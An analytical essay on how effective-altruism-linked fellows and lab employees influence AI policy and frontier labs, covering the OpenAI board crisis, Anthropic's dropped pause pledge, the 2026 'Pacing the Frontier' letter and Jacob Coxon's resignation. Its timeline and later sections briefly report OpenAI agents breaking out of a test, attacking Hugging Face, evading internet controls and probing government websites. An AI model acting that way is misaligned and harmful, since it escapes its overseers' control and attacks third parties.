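Matheny made the clearest claim of influence when he told colleagues at RAND that October that their analyses had "informed new export controls" and an important executive action that he expected the White House to take a week later. But "informed" might mean that RAND had supplied anything from a central idea to a footnote, and Matheny, as RAND's chief executive, had an obvious reason to tell his staff that their work mattered. RAND's analyses are also not the work of fellows, and there seems to be no public evidence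 that a fellow put any particular provision into the order.

It is also hard to know what Biden would have signed without these people. ChatGPT had made AI a political issue, and leading companies had already promised the White House that they would share safety information. Biden would probably have issued some order anyway, so the network's contribution was at most the difference between that order and the one he signed.

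Whatever it contributed did not last, because Trump withdrew the order early in 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it (AEI, *2025 Tech Year in Review*, 2025). Suppose that a staffer raises the chance of a useful rule by five percentage points. If the rule is part of an order that lasts 15 months, her work keeps it in force for about 23 extra days on average (0.05 × 1.25 years). If it is part of a law that lasts 15 years, the average gain is nine months. A law is much harder to pass, but working on one is still the better choice unless she would raise the chance of the rule by less than about 0.4 percentage points.

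The AI Safety Institute outlasted the order that led to it. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). A government office can therefore survive a change of president but lose much of its original purpose.

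Fellows in Congress are less exposed to a change of president. The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones. Republican senator Jim Banks had a Horizon fellow in his office when he and Warren wrote letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's business in China. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would make chipmakers offer their best chips to American customers before foreign ones. His office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

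Even if the fellow wrote every word of the bill, it would be hard to show that Banks needed persuading. Fellows usually work for people who want their help, and a senator who already favours export controls will gladly accept an expert on them. The fellow may only have improved the bill's drafting, a useful but much smaller effect than changing the senator's mind. Two other fellows worked on export controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Both received offers to stay on in government, so their employers at least found them useful.

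### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, which tests the most advanced AI models. His background suited the job, but Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had declared it a risk to the military's supply chain.

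Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* says that Burns lasted four days before the administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised that he had worked there. A Commerce Department official instead told Mitchell that the department had decided to "move in a different direction". Her sources said that Burns was still being onboarded when the department selected Chris Fall, a scientist who had served in the first Trump administration.

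According to all the accounts, the department picked Burns and replaced him within days. The reported reason for replacing him fits the timing, but it comes from unnamed sources and the department has not publicly confirmed it. His former employer seems to have been enough reason to replace him. None of these reports says that Burns belonged to EA or that a student group or fellowship helped him get the job.

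Fall resigned about three months later, and the administration gave no reason, NDTV reports. By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent head. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that it had also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared politicians would alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

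### The campaign against effective altruism

Hegseth had attacked effective altruism by name during the February dispute. In a statement reprinted in Independent Sentinel's *Anthropic Wants Power Reserved for Elected Officials*, he accused Anthropic of hiding behind the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric". The attacks on the movement became a campaign in September, after several heads of AI companies called for slower development and Trump dismissed fears of AI as a hoax.

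The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on social media. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety "comes from a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former AI czar, said that groups linked to the movement belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Scribner (2026) collected these statements for Axios in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

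A memo then began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. AFP later called it "a White House memo", which suggests more official backing than Curi and Caputo describe. The memo claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "shrimp over families", a reference to the movement's interest in animal welfare. It also names Dario Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network.

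The memo is right that EA donors paid for much early work on AI safety, and that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy. But Amodei was an early signatory of the Giving What We Can pledge, not a founder of the organisation. The memo also presents abortion and civil rights for "digital minds" as alarming topics without directly connecting them to Amodei. An adviser wrote it to persuade Trump, so it is better evidence of what Trump's allies thought would persuade him than of what the EA movement does.

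Conservative newspapers also investigated the funding. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, published in the Washington Examiner, Crozier (2026) argued that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI. Such ties are worth reporting, but they don't show whether the warnings are wrong.

The Harvard Salient, a conservative student magazine, has accused EA organisations of turning Harvard into "an ideological conversion institute for future effective altruists" and of steering members into jobs, including posts at government AI watchdogs. According to the magazine, organisers on six-figure salaries help run supposedly student-led groups, attend classes and look for sympathetic professors. It also says that Kairos and CEA attract students with money and career help, then make further support depend on the students' devotion to the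 cause.

The replies confirm some of this. Matt Reardon, co-president of the Network for EA Support and Training (NEST), said that its staff arrange speakers, organise food for social events and meet interested students. He said he was "not opposed to community builders attending classes if they're welcomed to do so". The other co-president, Sarah Bluhm, said that NEST gives advice and resources, that students choose their own officers and programmes, and that attending classes is not part of any NEST role. The magazine treated these answers as double-speak. They differ on how much the staff do, but both are consistent with students making the decisions.

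The charge that help goes only to students who "proclaim absolute fidelity" needs better evidence, such as a case of a member losing funding after disagreeing. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist and one of the group's faculty advisers, said he knew of no ideological test for its fellowships, but he also said the group did not consult him on its decisions, so he may not have known. The claim that many graduates of the Harvard group became influential, including as officials at government AI safety bodies, is like other lists of successful alumni in that it leaves out the members who did something else.

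Zachary Robinson, the head of CEA, said in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that "our ideas are just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". He saw the attention as a chance to explain them, and pointed out that global health had received much more money than AI for many years. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement had no leader, even if its story sometimes went untold. These are fair answers to the charge that the movement is a cult, but they don't address who should pay for a senator's AI adviser.

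*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes the campaign as an attempt to discredit wider worries about AI before they turn into laws. The campaign may not be working, since 63 per cent of Americans in a Politico poll cited in the article said that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Still, effective altruism is an easy target. In a 2024 survey of its members, about 70 per cent leaned left, 69 per cent were men and 75 per cent were white, and their average age was 32.

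### Private money in public offices

One can object to these placements without relying on the memo or disliking effective altruism. American voters can look up who gave money to a senator's campaign, but few will know who pays the senator's AI adviser. If a wealthy donor pays for advisers who share the donor's view of a disputed question, that view gets a hearing inside the office that other citizens' views don't. No one voted for this, and it would be unfair even if the donor were right about AI.

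Some critics object mainly to a financial conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, told the Washington Examiner that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" to work on laws about itself. His criticism applies better to a fellow who comes straight from OpenAI than to a biologist paid by a foundation. Moskovitz did have a financial interest until 2025, when he gave up his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million. But critics could still object to private funding without such an investment, since a donor who owns no shares can still have strong opinions about what the law should be.

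One donor can also make a view seem more widely held than it is. A senator might hear an argument from a Horizon fellow, read it again in a CSET report and conclude that two independent experts agree, even though the same foundation had funded both organisations. The senator could be misled even if both experts were sincere.

Defenders reply that without privately funded experts, officials would often have none. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment by the donor-advising group Founders Pledge, recommends Horizon because the government lacks people who understand AI and biosecurity. The federal testing centre's small budget and vacant top job support that view. Officials without their own experts must rely on companies. Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, almost six times what Good Ventures gave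 Horizon the following year.

The comparison with lobbying has limits, because fellows work inside the offices that lobbyists try to influence. But other interests pay for fellows too, and scientific societies have sent them to Congress since the 1970s. Horizon says that "fellows' work is entirely driven by their host organization". A senator can ignore a fellow's advice, and voters can still remove the senator.

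This is a good reason to have fellows, but a weaker one for private donors to fund them. At Horizon's mid-level rate, 15 congressional fellows would cost about $2.3 million a year, which Congress could easily afford. But public funding would not satisfy everyone. The government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary, and his critics still objected, so they must have been objecting at least partly to his connections or views.

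Disclosure is the more practical remedy. An office could publish each fellow's funder, previous employer and policy areas, and a fellow with a financial interest in a company could stay out of decisions about it. Other advisers and reporters could then check whether a bill favoured the funder. That would deal with the secrecy, but the funder would still have more influence than people who can't afford to fund a fellow.

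### When an affiliation becomes a liability

A hostile administration can also use disclosure to identify whom to exclude. Membership in a network helps people when those making appointments trust it, as Republican presidents trusted the Federalist Society, but counts against them if power passes to people who don't.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unaffiliated expert has a 4 per cent chance of getting a senior post under any government. Joining a network raises this to 8 per cent under a friendly government and cuts it to 1 per cent under a hostile one. If each kind of government holds power half the time, a member's average chance is 4.5 per cent, only slightly better than an outsider's. If governments are hostile 60 per cent of the time, it falls to 3.8 per cent, which is lower than if she had not joined.

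A student who joins at 20 can't know who will be president when she is 45. Both parties will probably have held the presidency by then, and her old membership will be easy to find. The risk that it will count against her is greatest for the senior jobs that make recruiting students for influence attractive, because the White House checks the head of an agency more carefully than a junior analyst. A fellow in a friendly senator's office may have no problem until she is offered a promotion.

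Suspicion of the network can also hurt people outside it. Burns may have lost his post because of a former employer, and someone who joined Anthropic for the engineering could face the same suspicion as the company's most committed effective altruist. The best-qualified people to test AI models have often worked at frontier labs, so excluding them makes it harder for the government to check those companies.

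Members can respond by dropping the label. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruist", and her brother has also said that he is not one. Both may be sincere, though opponents of the movement can treat every denial as concealment. If people who still share the movement's aims stop using its name, it will have fewer defenders in office and will find it harder to tell how many recruits it has kept.

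Horizon protects itself by working with both parties and accepting fellows who disagree with its funders. A source close to it told the Washington Examiner that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism and of export controls, and some have published essays attacking apocalyptic arguments about AI. If these views are typical, a Republican senator has little reason to fear a Horizon fellow, but a donor who hoped to buy agreement is mostly paying for expertise, which is closer to the talent rationale.

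## Frontier labs: employees who joined out of concern about AI risk

A graduate who joins a frontier lab out of concern about AI can be working on the most advanced models within months, and her position doesn't depend on who wins the next election. The long delay that weakens the case for recruiting future senators therefore hardly matters here. It is much less certain that the lab will act differently because she is there.

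An employee who joined a frontier lab out of concern about AI risk has several ways to change what the lab does. She can do safety research, for instance on how to detect a model that hides its aims, though managers decide how much computing power she gets and whether her findings delay a product. She can write internal policy that sets conditions, such as safeguards the lab must have before it trains a stronger model. She can also advise the lab's leaders privately for as long as they trust her.

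An employee's other methods put her job at risk. If she refuses a task, a colleague will probably do it. If she resigns publicly, outsiders may listen because she has worked there, but she loses her access. Acting with colleagues is more powerful, since a lab can easily replace one researcher but not several hundred.

### How OpenAI's staff brought back Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. A non-profit controlled the company, and its directors could dismiss him without asking investors or staff. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

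People still disagree about how much the OpenAI board's removal of Altman had to do with safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm that reviewed the removal for OpenAI concluded that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

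Toner is about the best example of a student recruit who reached power quickly. She got involved in EA at the University of Melbourne, worked at Open Philanthropy and joined OpenAI's board in 2021, before she was 30. Tasha McCauley, another of the four, also had ties to EA but came from the technology business. Toner and McCauley helped to remove the head of the leading AI company and lost their own seats within a week.

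The staff's threat worked because Microsoft's offer made it credible and nearly everyone joined in. Their motives are harder to establish. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Many also resented a board that wouldn't explain itself, and some probably signed because their colleagues had. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, voted as a director to dismiss Altman, then signed the letter asking for him back. Nobody has published how many signatories took their jobs out of concern about AI risk, let alone how many had belonged to a student group.

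### The departures of 2024

Four months before the crisis, OpenAI had set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

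Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance there, had resigned a month earlier. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. When the press reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would not enforce them. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter asking companies to drop such agreements and allow criticism from staff. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that the signatories wanted protection from retaliation. Six of the 13 stayed anonymous, according to The Hill.

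The people who left won better terms for leaving, but there is little sign that they changed how OpenAI built its models. OpenAI also lost some of the employees most likely to object in the future. Leike's move to Anthropic helped that company's safety research and made it a stronger competitor.

Their warnings may have had more effect outside the company. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read forecast AI 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, reports that Kokotajlo also testified at a 2026 Senate hearing on rogue AI. Few junior researchers who stayed at OpenAI have probably reached as many lawmakers.

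Kokotajlo had been a doctoral student in philosophy and had worked at small AI research non-profits. Leike had worked in academic research and at DeepMind. Neither seems to have entered the field through an undergraduate group, although public accounts of their careers rarely address this. The six anonymous signatories can't be traced.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought a company more worried about the risks should be among those building advanced AI. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped the pledge in a new version in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a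 significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is an uncomfortable case for anyone who hopes to influence labs from inside. He had exactly the right job to do that, and the company's commitment became weaker.

The defence is that one lab pausing alone would have achieved little. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026) estimates that removing any one company would slow AI by less than 10 per cent. The company's staff and computing power would mostly move to rivals, and progress might speed up because the leading project would have more of both. On that estimate, a lab that stopped for a year would delay the frontier by at most about five weeks. The lab would also lose its place among the companies that governments consult.

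Critics can reply that a pledge to pause matters most in a close race. A rule that lapses whenever a competitor is near leaves the company free to carry on in the situation people were worried about. The old pledge might also have pressed other labs to make similar promises. Both arguments are reasonable, and much depends on whether the rivals would have carried on.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether Karnofsky kept his aims and changed his mind about how to achieve them, or gradually adopted his employer's view. Either way, he would count as retained in figures on how long people stay in EA. He didn't come through a student group, since he had worked at a hedge fund before GiveWell. There seems to be no public record of how the rest of Anthropic's staff divided over the change.

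### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI could soon automate AI research and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" that would make a slowdown possible, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. They argued that the effort had to be international because no company or country was in a position to slow down alone.

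The distinction let people with different views sign. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the tools would not become excessive, while Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to panicking. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race" and wanted companies to slow down together.

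*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Andrew Trask's count of signatures, which uses staff totals from LinkedIn for each company. These totals include many employees who are not researchers, so the share of staff who signed understates support among people who build models.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
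| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

About 90 per cent of OpenAI's staff signed the letter to bring back Altman and threatened to leave, whereas the signatories of the 2026 letter made no threats. One critic quoted by The AI Daily Brief summed up their request as "Please government, stop the very work I am doing". That is unfair to people who believe a rival would take over the work if they stopped, but it does show why the letter was a weak form of pressure.

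Calling the letter pressure from staff is also odd, because Amodei signed it, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Fortune (2026) found it striking that such fierce competitors agreed. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work on pacing, and Anthropic said it supported the petition. Employees may have made it easier for their bosses to say this, but some of the bosses evidently agreed already.

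Neither the letter nor the count shows how the signatories became concerned about AI. Some must have belonged to student groups. Asking them would probably show how many, but nobody seems to have done so.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Six weeks later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left after four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that it would have to.

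His former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed publicly and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at over 10 per cent. Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*).

A Wall Street Journal profile, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, traces a former Anthropic employee's worry about AI to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he read at school. He won medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, studied at Cambridge, joined a circle of rationalists in London (people interested in rigorous reasoning, many of them worried about AI) and tried commodity trading. He joined OpenAI in 2023 through a residency for researchers new to AI. Three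 of the six people on his olympiad team ended up working for AI labs. The profile mentions no student group.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who thinks fears about AI risk are overblown, argues instead in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon was already a committed believer and took jobs at the labs to change them from inside. His main evidence is a reported scholarship of $20,159 in 2022 from Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation. He concedes that records naming the recipients no longer seem to be public. Even if Coxon received the money, it came two years after he graduated, so he wouldn't be a simple case of undergraduate recruitment.

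Jacob Coxon's career doesn't fit a plan of infiltration very well. Will DePue, a former colleague at OpenAI, called him a "normal researcher", and Coxon stayed in pretraining when a friend urged him to leave because it might be dangerous. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that he chose Anthropic for its reputation on safety and moved to safety work only a week before he quit. He seems to have spent three years on work that worried him, which may be more common than infiltration.

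### Staff pressure and security incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic paused several kinds of work between the letter and the end of September. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Reuters and the Press Trust of India.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break out of a test and attack the AI company Hugging Face |
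| 28 July | Employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses work on its Astra model that doesn't meet stricter controls |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it has paused some training for two weeks |
| 31 August | Anthropic says it has halted outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier training |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for the industry to pace AI; Altman and Elon Musk agree |
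| 20–25 September | An OpenAI agent evades internet controls; OpenAI pauses other training and use of tools by its most capable models |
| 28 September | The press reports that OpenAI has shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

Coxon can't have caused the August pauses, because they came before he resigned. The companies also paused training and tests of the kind that had gone wrong, as one would expect if they were responding to the incidents. The September pause came after his resignation, but in both press accounts the cause was a security failure. The Press Trust of India reports a specific trigger on 20 September, while the Associated Press connects the pause with earlier incidents in which agents probed government websites.

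Employees are more likely to have influenced the public statements. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the July letter almost at once, though Altman was already discussing slower development. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, connects his remarks with the models that had escaped. Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon resigned. It proposed placing independent evaluators inside the labs, as FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* notes, and OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment to do so. Amodei had signed the July letter, so Coxon's resignation probably affected the essay's timing and the attention it received more than it affected his views.

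The incidents also made the employees more persuasive. Coxon told TIME in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* that the Hugging Face attack made the escape of an AI system seem plausible to him. Researchers had resigned with similar warnings in 2024, and no comparable pauses followed. This suggests the later pauses were mainly a response to the incidents rather than to employees' warnings. Staff who had worried about such failures for years may have persuaded their managers to treat the attack as more than an ordinary bug, but too little about those discussions is public to tell.

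### The Stanford Review's claim of coordination

In October The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, claimed that effective altruists had used the letter, the Hugging Face incident and Coxon's resignation in a "premeditated effort" to win support for a slowdown. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had given the letter organisational support. The Review linked Guidelight's leaders to effective altruism through past jobs, an EA Forum account and political donations, and it linked Encode to the movement through its funders. It drew similar links to METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the July attack.

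Its evidence about Coxon is more specific. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted, and Kokotajlo and Encode's general counsel were among the first to repost him. His account was less than a week old and had no followers. According to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, the technology publication Pirate Wires later reported that a communications firm with clients in AI safety had tried to book an interview for him the next day. Coxon had told Fox News that he had "not at all" worked with third parties.

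Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. He told the Washington Post that he hadn't worked with any organisation to promote his post before publishing it. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) reports that he did gather about ten people in a group chat to spread it. If the report about the firm is right, his answer to Fox News was misleading at best. The Washington Post said that people had called him a plant "with little evidence". Althouse replied in *I'm real and these are my real beliefs* (2026) that little evidence is still some evidence.

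This is decent evidence that people helped to publicise a resignation, but poor evidence of a plan that covered the whole summer. The agents' attack on Hugging Face did happen, and OpenAI disclosed its own part in it. The organisers' role in the letter was public, and over a thousand people from rival companies chose to sign. The Review also uses the label "effective altruist" loosely, applying it to Jason Crawford, who is better known for promoting faster technological progress. It says that Jaan Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, though its president is Max Tegmark.

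People who agree about a danger have often worked together and promote one another's warnings, as their opponents do. The fair complaint is about disclosure, since readers might judge a resignation differently if they knew a publicist was involved. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* (2026), the host asked whether there had been an EA media conspiracy. The writer Jasmine Sun instead described a movement that had argued for some time about whether to court figures like Sanders and Tucker Carlson at all.

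Some former student organisers do appear in the Review. Ajeya Cotra, who co-founded EA Berkeley, worked on the investigation of the July attack. But she did so from METR, which is outside the labs, and an organiser is not a typical recruit.

### Whether safety-minded staff restrain a lab

Goertzel says 80,000 Hours has spent years telling bright young people to join the labs and change them from within, and he admits this "isn't a stupid idea". Somebody will build these systems, and a company is more likely to notice a dangerous result if some of its researchers are looking for one. Employees also learn things that outsiders can't. Hubinger's public support for Coxon carried weight because he still worked at Anthropic.

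In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that people who fear AI have only accelerated its development. They provided early money and talented staff to companies that now race one another. Safety research can also speed up AI development. Safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which made ChatGPT good enough to sell.

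The direct harm an ordinary employee does by speeding up AI development is probably tiny. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, one more makes it 0.1 per cent faster, and the lab accounts for a tenth of the frontier's speed. The new researcher then speeds up the frontier by 0.01 per cent, or about 50 minutes a year, and by less if somebody else would have taken the job. But the lab loses just as little if she resigns in protest, so she can't sensibly claim both that she is too replaceable to do harm and that the company will listen because it can't do without her. Her value has to come from unusually good safety work, trusted advice or what she can tell the public.

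A lab's founders differ from its employees, just as Sam Bankman-Fried differed from an employee of an oil company. Without Amodei and his colleagues there would be no Anthropic. They can claim credit for its safety research and for helping to make caution respectable, but they are also responsible for adding a powerful competitor to the AI race. The letter they signed in 2026 describes that race as the reason no company can slow down.

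People who join a lab to restrain it also have reasons to become less critical. Salaries are high, and unvested shares give them a reason to stay another year. Even employees who plan to give their money away have a reason to want the share price to rise. Colleagues may influence them more than money does, just as peers influenced students at Bennington. Coxon described "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. He said many colleagues accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as they could. That is a respectable choice for an individual, but if every employee makes it, the company meets no resistance from its staff.

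Coxon also thought that more people at OpenAI were there just for the money or hadn't considered the stakes. If all the graduates worried about AI risk stayed away, labs would employ more people like that. This is a good argument for taking safety jobs, but a weaker one for spending three years on pretraining. Coxon answered "Definitely" when asked whether he regretted his pretraining work.

### When AI does more of the research

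A threat to stop work matters less if the work can continue. If a share *q* of the staff walks out and AI does a share *a* of the research without them, the lab loses roughly

*q* × (1 − *a*)

of its output. Suppose that everyone at Anthropic who signed the July letter left, 9.8 per cent of the staff. The company would lose 9.8 per cent of its research if AI did none of it, but only 1 per cent if AI did nine tenths.

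Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude, its AI model, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings. People still supervised the work, so the formula doesn't yet apply even to that share. While AI needs supervisors, a walkout could still reduce research and development by about 10 per cent or more, because the agents that the departing employees supervised would sit idle or run unchecked.

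Each remaining employee may then have more power. If a lab needed only 50 people to direct its agents, five who refused together would be a serious problem, so managers would probably fill those jobs with people they expected to be loyal. A mass threat to resign, like the one at OpenAI in November 2023, would put much less pressure on a company that could run for months without most of its staff.

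Employees may also know less about what is going on, which would leave them less to warn the public about. OpenAI took about a week to find that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). If AI systems do most of the research and people read summaries of it, researchers who resign will have less to reveal, and outside evaluators with access to the full records could become more useful than sympathetic employees.

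The advantage of speed may therefore not last for student recruitment. Someone already at a lab can refuse, advise or resign while the company still depends on researchers like her. By the time a first-year student graduates in 2030, the labs may have far fewer jobs for new researchers, and the people already there may have decided most of what she hoped to influence.
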